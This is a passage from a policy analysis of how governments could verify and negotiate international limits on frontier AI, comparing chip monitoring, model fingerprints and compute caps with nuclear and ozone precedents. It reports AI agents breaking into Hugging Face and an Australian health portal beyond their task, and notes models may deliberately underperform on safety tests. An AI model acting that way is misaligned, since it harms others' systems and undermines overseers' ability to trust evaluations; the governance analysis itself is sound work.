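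Baker and colleagues worry that a rival's companies might design or make the chips. Researchers have also repeatedly broken security features of this kind, in one case using a laptop. If four million H100s had a flaw that software could not fix, replacing them might cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of these problems, because both governments could examine them and attach them to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think one version, a small processor sealed in a box with the AI chip, could take less than two years to design and test.

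### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and then release a different one. To prevent this, a protected part of the chip could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test, and again when the model was in use. Changing a single number would change the fingerprint, so inspectors could detect a switch by comparing the two fingerprints, without seeing the model itself.

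Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is one to four years away. According to Ansari, large models need several chips working together, but the protected mode on current Nvidia chips does not support this. Baker and colleagues describe a British pilot in which the AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

Companies often adjust a model between testing and release, so an agreement would have to specify which changes required a new test. Even if the fingerprints match, the test may be unreliable, because the developer could have made the model do badly on dangerous tasks, or the model could have deliberately underperformed on its own.

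### Asking the people who know

Inspectors can learn a lot from staff without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini model. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Scher and Thiergart add that states could guarantee asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors could protect most trade secrets by keeping their questions narrow.

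It is much less clear how well this would work against a determined government, which could give the secret work to a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. That team could shrink as AI does more of the research.

The table compares the main methods. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates, except for chip meters, where they come from Ansari.

| Method | Does it exist? | What it would reveal | Time needed |
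|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | The techniques exist, but no international registry does | Owners, locations and numbers of chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | Buildings and cooling equipment | Under 1 year |
| Remote location checks | Designs exist | A chip's rough location | 2–4 years |
| Repeating parts of training | In research | Code, data and weights, unless the computers are secure | 1–5 years |
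| Secure chip meters | No working prototype | Amount of computing, and little else if well designed | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread |
| Model fingerprints | In limited form | Whether two models are identical | 1–4 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, in other fields | Whatever staff know, within agreed limits | Under 1 year |

Researchers agree on much of this but differ on how serious the gaps are. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often replace technology, since an inspector who can read the code doesn't need a special chip. Ansari emphasises that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* takes a middle position, finding that states could check rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort.

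Giving inspectors access would probably work less well in practice than in theory, because a government that considered its best model a military asset might prefer no agreement to letting a rival's inspectors read the code. The new equipment is therefore important mainly because it would let inspectors check compliance while seeing less.

### The limits of counting compute

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Governments could lower it, but cheating would then take fewer chips. The table shows roughly how long a hidden cluster of H100s would need to reach three possible limits. Newer chips would reach them sooner.

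| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 100 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

If the limit were 10²⁶ training operations, anyone who wanted to break it within a year would need a site large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding it. If it were 10²⁴, a single container would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed agreements with specific limits. Two would ban training above 10²⁷ operations, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴. The strictest would therefore be extremely hard to check, even though it would cover the most models.

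Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, giving an existing model extra training, or letting it use more computing power each time it answers. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. But it could let governments examine the newest models first and prepare defences before others catch up.

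None of these checks would work on models with public weights, because inspectors could not find every downloaded copy, and modifying a copy takes far less computing power than training the original model did. An agreement could require testing before the weights are published, but states could not withdraw them if publication proved to be a mistake.

The sample rule also covers only training and release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of an unreleased model, so a company could follow the rule and still cause a similar incident. To check how companies use models, inspectors would have to know where every copy was running. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few closely watched data centres, which might work for a company's secret models. Cankaya's proposed system could also check that a data centre ran only approved models, according to the forum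 version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Neither proposal would detect a few agents running on computers it didn't cover.

Military uses of AI may be even harder to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which wrote the Oxford report, expects severe political obstacles to checking AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Trump and Xi's reported understanding on human control of military decisions would probably be much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs.

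### How nuclear inspection compares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what countries declare about their nuclear material with what its inspectors find. It also uses cameras, satellite images and environmental samples to look for undeclared activity. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could use many of the same methods, and could sensibly start with the few companies that make advanced chips.

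Unlike nuclear material, which leaves traces that inspectors can collect, an AI chip looks from a distance like any other computer equipment. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with uranium. AI inspectors would also have to work inside busy commercial data centres full of customers' private information.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an earlier study by Baker, still finds that preparation could make the problems of verifying an AI agreement no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes developing secure ways to check hardware and an initial, incomplete system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis. Ansari adds that AI monitoring equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's methods.

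*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that, under the nuclear system, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Many developing countries want help building AI capacity, so a similar exchange might persuade them to accept inspections. But inspections alone cannot make a country comply. The IAEA reports suspected violations, and governments then have to agree on a response.

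Governments have sometimes changed an agreement to fit what they could check. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), by early 1963 the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections each side would allow per year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they and the British instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside the testing country, and left underground tests legal.

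### Is verification holding up an agreement?

The difficulty of verification does not explain why governments have no binding agreement now. No negotiated limit on frontier models has failed because governments couldn't agree on inspections. The United States rejects global governance of AI in principle, and the summit declarations contain hardly anything that an inspector could check. Governments could also start with rules that are easier to verify. A duty to give notice of very large training runs would burden companies little, so they would have less reason to hide a run than if it were banned.

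If both governments wanted a strict limit, verification could become the main obstacle. Slow detection makes cheating more attractive, and today's methods might miss a hidden cluster for months. Vance's answer suggests this worry already influences American thinking, and the Asia Society warns that concerns about access and verification could disrupt the US–China talks on AI safety.

Governments have not tried very hard to solve the problem. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical questions were getting little or no work in early 2025. The main funding they identified was $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025, a tiny fraction of the AI investment Macron announced at the Paris summit. More recently, Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song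 and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen summit, says the available methods "vary in maturity" and calls for more research and testing.

Engineers also need to know what governments want to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, which develops verification tools, asks governments and companies which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. If governments wait for a crisis before answering, they will have inspectors and whistleblowers but probably not the secure hardware. Ansari warns that they may also lose their best chance to install it, because tracking new chips will become harder if more countries learn to make them.

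## Is a binding global agreement needed, and what could produce one?

Governments will pay for inspections only if they want a treaty that requires them, and many don't want one. Some experts think binding global limits on AI are urgent, while others think national laws are enough or that any binding rule written now would do harm. In mid-2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into computers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face and to the Australian government. Diplomats and company leaders responded with meetings and promises, but the new international texts were all voluntary.

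### How much agreement is enough?

The Future of Life Institute is among the main campaigners for a binding limit. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. After world leaders discussed AI at the UN in September 2026, the institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required "practical solutions". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty that would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations.

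The best argument for a binding agreement is that a country's own laws can't protect it from AI developed elsewhere. If a company loses control of a system that can copy itself across the internet, computers everywhere are at risk, whatever the local law. The company and its home country get most of the profit from continuing development but bear only part of the damage, so they will accept more risk than the rest of the world would. Waiting also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because as algorithms improve, violators need fewer chips to train a dangerous model.

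Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) prefer to strengthen what they call a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. They argue that rivalry between states and badly functioning international bodies make anything more ambitious unrealistic. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute similarly told Stokel-Walker that measures that can work at national level should stay there. This approach lets governments try different rules and copy the ones that work, and a mistake in one country does not bind the others. The EU and California already have much the same requirements for large developers without a treaty.

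The approach depends heavily on the United States and China, though. National laws would be enough if both countries had strict ones, but each would want to know that the other was enforcing its own. Giving each other that assurance would require something close to a treaty.

The Trump administration opposes global rules partly to protect American sovereignty. Even some people who want AI to slow down share a different objection, that early rules are likely to be wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to show what needed fixing. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A treaty signed then could have delayed useful products without making anyone much safer, and treaties are usually harder to correct than national laws.

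| View | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty is urgent | Incidents become more harmful and cross borders, or companies move risky work to countries with weaker rules | Methods of controlling models keep up as the models improve |
| National laws and small coalitions are enough | Regulators get companies to delay or fix dangerous models, and incidents become rarer | Governments refuse to enforce their rules because a foreign rival has none |
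| Binding rules now would do harm | Fixed limits soon catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones | A serious accident happens that an existing proposal would have prevented |

In 2026, an American company's agents got into computers in other countries, which makes a good case for a binding duty to report and contain incidents. The case for a cap on capabilities still rests largely on forecasts. Supporters of a cap reply that the decisive evidence might be a catastrophe, after which a treaty would be too late. How much proof to require therefore depends on whether the world could recover from the worst accidents, and experts disagree widely about that.

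### Does it take a crisis?

In March 2026, before either break-in, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress may be possible only after a disaster. They see little reason for the main players to move before then. The United States gains little from a treaty that restricts its companies, because it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept outsiders having access to its companies' model weights. Most other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrain it. Regulators are also short of money. The paper's writers compare the €1 billion that the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing the AI Act with an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026.

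A crisis could change this for a short time by making inaction more expensive than agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues identify four things that decide whether governments use the opportunity:

- People have to see the event as a shared threat and not as one organisation's failure.
- Somebody needs accepted authority to act quickly.
- A law, forum or emergency procedure has to exist already.
- The main players' interests have to stay aligned long enough for reforms to last.

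The financial crisis of 2007–08 met all four conditions fairly well. Banks were failing in every major economy at once, experts understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks and the G20 were there to respond. Governments created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and agreed on the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital.

The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. The UK reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack produced very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, yet governments mostly handled it in their own ways. World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic treaty until May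 2025.

These cases show that a crisis can help produce an agreement, but not that one is necessary, because the paper covers only crises. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 and blinding laser weapons in 1995 without waiting for a disaster. The most successful case in the paper produced Basel III, which is a set of standards that countries choose to write into their own laws, not a treaty. Roberts and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI.

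Chernobyl is a better precedent for a treaty. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a convention requiring states to give prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Negotiators could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. This supports the paper's main recommendation, to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties now and agree in advance on which AI risks are unacceptable. But the 1986 convention did not limit nuclear power, and a treaty on reactor safety took another eight years.

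### What followed the break-ins of 2026

In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it.

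| Step in 2026 | Already under way before July? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US framework for reviewing new models (August) | Yes, under an order from June | Voluntary |
| EU requests for information (from August) | Yes, the powers come from the 2024 AI Act | Binding |
| UN Security Council briefing (23 September) | No | None |
| US–China incident channel (September) | Partly, since the two had agreed in May to hold talks | No published legal duty |
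| White House accord with six companies (29 September) | No | Voluntary |
| Paris Call (9 November) | No | Voluntary |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI (16 November) | No, but it relies on existing law | A court could bind OpenAI |

California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Of the steps in the table, only the lawsuit and the EU's requests have legal force, and both depend on laws that existed before the break-ins. All the measures governments created afterwards were voluntary. This fits Wilkinson and colleagues' finding that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones.

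Their four conditions also help explain why no binding rule resulted. The break-ins were easy to treat as one company's problem. Amodei wants others to take the Hugging Face attack very seriously, but admits that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Australia heard about its own incident three months late, which left little chance of a joint response while the news was fresh.

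Nobody had both the authority and the will to impose a rule. The Security Council had the authority, but any permanent member could have vetoed a rule, and the newer UN bodies have no mandate to negotiate. The main players' interests also didn't align as they had in 2008. The incident harmed a private company and an Australian portal, while the American government still wanted its companies to stay ahead of China's.

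These incidents were probably too small to test the crisis argument. But its supporters could say the same of any incident that doesn't lead to a treaty, so the argument is hard to test unless they say in advance how much harm would be enough. Five months is also a short time for diplomacy, although it was enough to produce a treaty after Chernobyl.

### Company leaders call for a slower pace

Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies themselves and began before the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop AI development if necessary. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

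In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

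Amodei published his essay on 12 September, days after a researcher left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outrun people's ability to control it. He also fears that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable could hijack computers across the whole internet, doing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach that level could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

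1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

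Only the evaluators have made much progress. Anthropic has started working with them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. A joint speed limit would be legally risky for the companies because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The companies also have strong financial reasons not to slow down. Basu notes that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

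Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, but this holds only if rivals slow down too. If American companies are four months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead disappears after eight months, because the Americans will have made four months' worth of progress and the Chinese eight. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers relied on copying American advances, but few governments would want to depend on that.

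He also compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The comparison is useful but only partly encouraging. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, but both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. The speed of research inside an AI company is much harder to see, and a limit on one measure of progress would similarly push developers to advance on others.

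Amodei's proposal is also more modest than the headlines suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants the US to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. The essay concentrates on American legislation, including a speed limit on self-improving AI. Passing domestic laws first might be sensible, since the US could hardly promise China a limit it had no power to impose at home.

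### Middle powers and narrow pacts

Middle powers such as the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Canada are influential but cannot match the US or China in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can still keep some control over their technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that the UK help organise them. The UK will chair the G20 in 2027, and Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using that position to seek global rules against loss of control over AI, but says that the US and China would have to support them.

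Middle powers have some leverage. The EU is a large market, a Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. A coalition could set common conditions for selling frontier models in its members' markets and threaten to restrict supplies of these machines and memory. But its members rely on American chips, models and military protection. The columnist Gideon Rachman warns in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse. A coalition is therefore more likely to produce shared tests and a draft treaty than a limit on companies in California.

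Governments could also start with a subject on which the US and China have little reason to cheat, such as reporting incidents. A pact could follow the Chernobyl convention: if AI developed in one country attacked computers in another, the first country would have to warn the second. Under that rule, Washington would have had to alert Australia as soon as it knew about the Medicare breach. But no general federal law requires American developers to tell their own government about incidents, so the pact would work only if Congress passed one.

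A pact on nuclear command would require a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The US, the UK and France jointly made a similar statement in 2022, as did Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2024, so Russia is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has not. Inspectors could hardly check the software that controls another country's missiles, but governments might keep even an unverified promise because none wants to lose control of its own weapons. However, a military that feared a surprise attack might still give AI more and more of the analysis, until the person in charge had only minutes to approve its advice.

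The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method, so Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make them would add less than it seems to. It would be most useful if it required states to make companies test their models and stop them from giving dangerous help. None of these pacts would slow the development of more capable models, but they could establish regular reporting and shared evidence, which negotiators of a stricter treaty would need.

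### A treaty that waits for the key states

A government that fears restraining its companies alone could sign a treaty that takes effect only once its rivals have joined. This removes the worst outcome in a stag hunt, which is to hold back alone, but the temptation to cheat remains once the treaty is in force.

The condition could be that members hold a set share of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. If that share were two-thirds, the US, which has 75%, could meet the condition without China. All countries except China together hold 85%, so only a threshold above 85% would guarantee that both the US and China were members.

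Such a condition gives each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, for example, cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later, the US and China are among those that have not, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Most countries have stopped testing anyway, so the treaty has probably done some good, but a similar delay on AI would outlast many generations of models.

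Otto Barten, who co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, proposed a different condition in 2024. States would join now and promise to halt unsafe training only when AI came dangerously close to escaping human control. This might attract governments that doubt the danger, because they would expect never to have to stop. But the companies closest to that point would have the most to lose from a halt, so the treaty would need a specific test for when to stop and an independent body to run it. Governments have not agreed on either since they promised shared risk thresholds in Seoul.

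### How the ozone treaty became binding

The Montreal Protocol is the most hopeful precedent for turning a vague agreement into strict limits. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits but committed them to research and cooperation and gave them a forum for negotiating limits.

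Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the loss. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. These tighter limits needed no new ratification because the treaty let members adopt them by majority vote. Every UN member state has since joined.

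The protocol also dealt with states that might have stayed out. It could not take effect until at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members then had to stop trading in them with non-members, so staying out meant losing customers and supplies. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and later a fund to help them.

Parts of the Montreal Protocol could work for AI. Treaty members might refuse to sell advanced chips to nonmembers, and they could offer poorer countries the help with skills and computing that many of them want from the UN. American CFC producers came to support international limits in 1986, when they faced stricter rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. AI companies that expect regulation have the same reason to want it everywhere.

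The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails mainly because countries would have to give up more to limit AI than they did to cut CFCs. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, whereas a company that stops improving its models has nothing equivalent to sell. American officials also calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if other countries did not follow. Few officials in Washington believe the same about pausing AI development, because a rival could use the pause to get ahead and, unlike with CFCs, might gain a military advantage.

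Scientists could check their predictions about the ozone layer by measuring it, but AI researchers have no comparable way to measure how close a model is to escaping control. Governments would therefore argue about both the size of the danger and the cost of avoiding it. They could still follow the order of the ozone talks and first agree on a forum, reporting duties and a way to add limits later. The Vienna Convention became useful because the largest producer of CFCs, the United States, was already pushing for cuts. An AI convention would likewise need the country with most of the computing power to push for limits.
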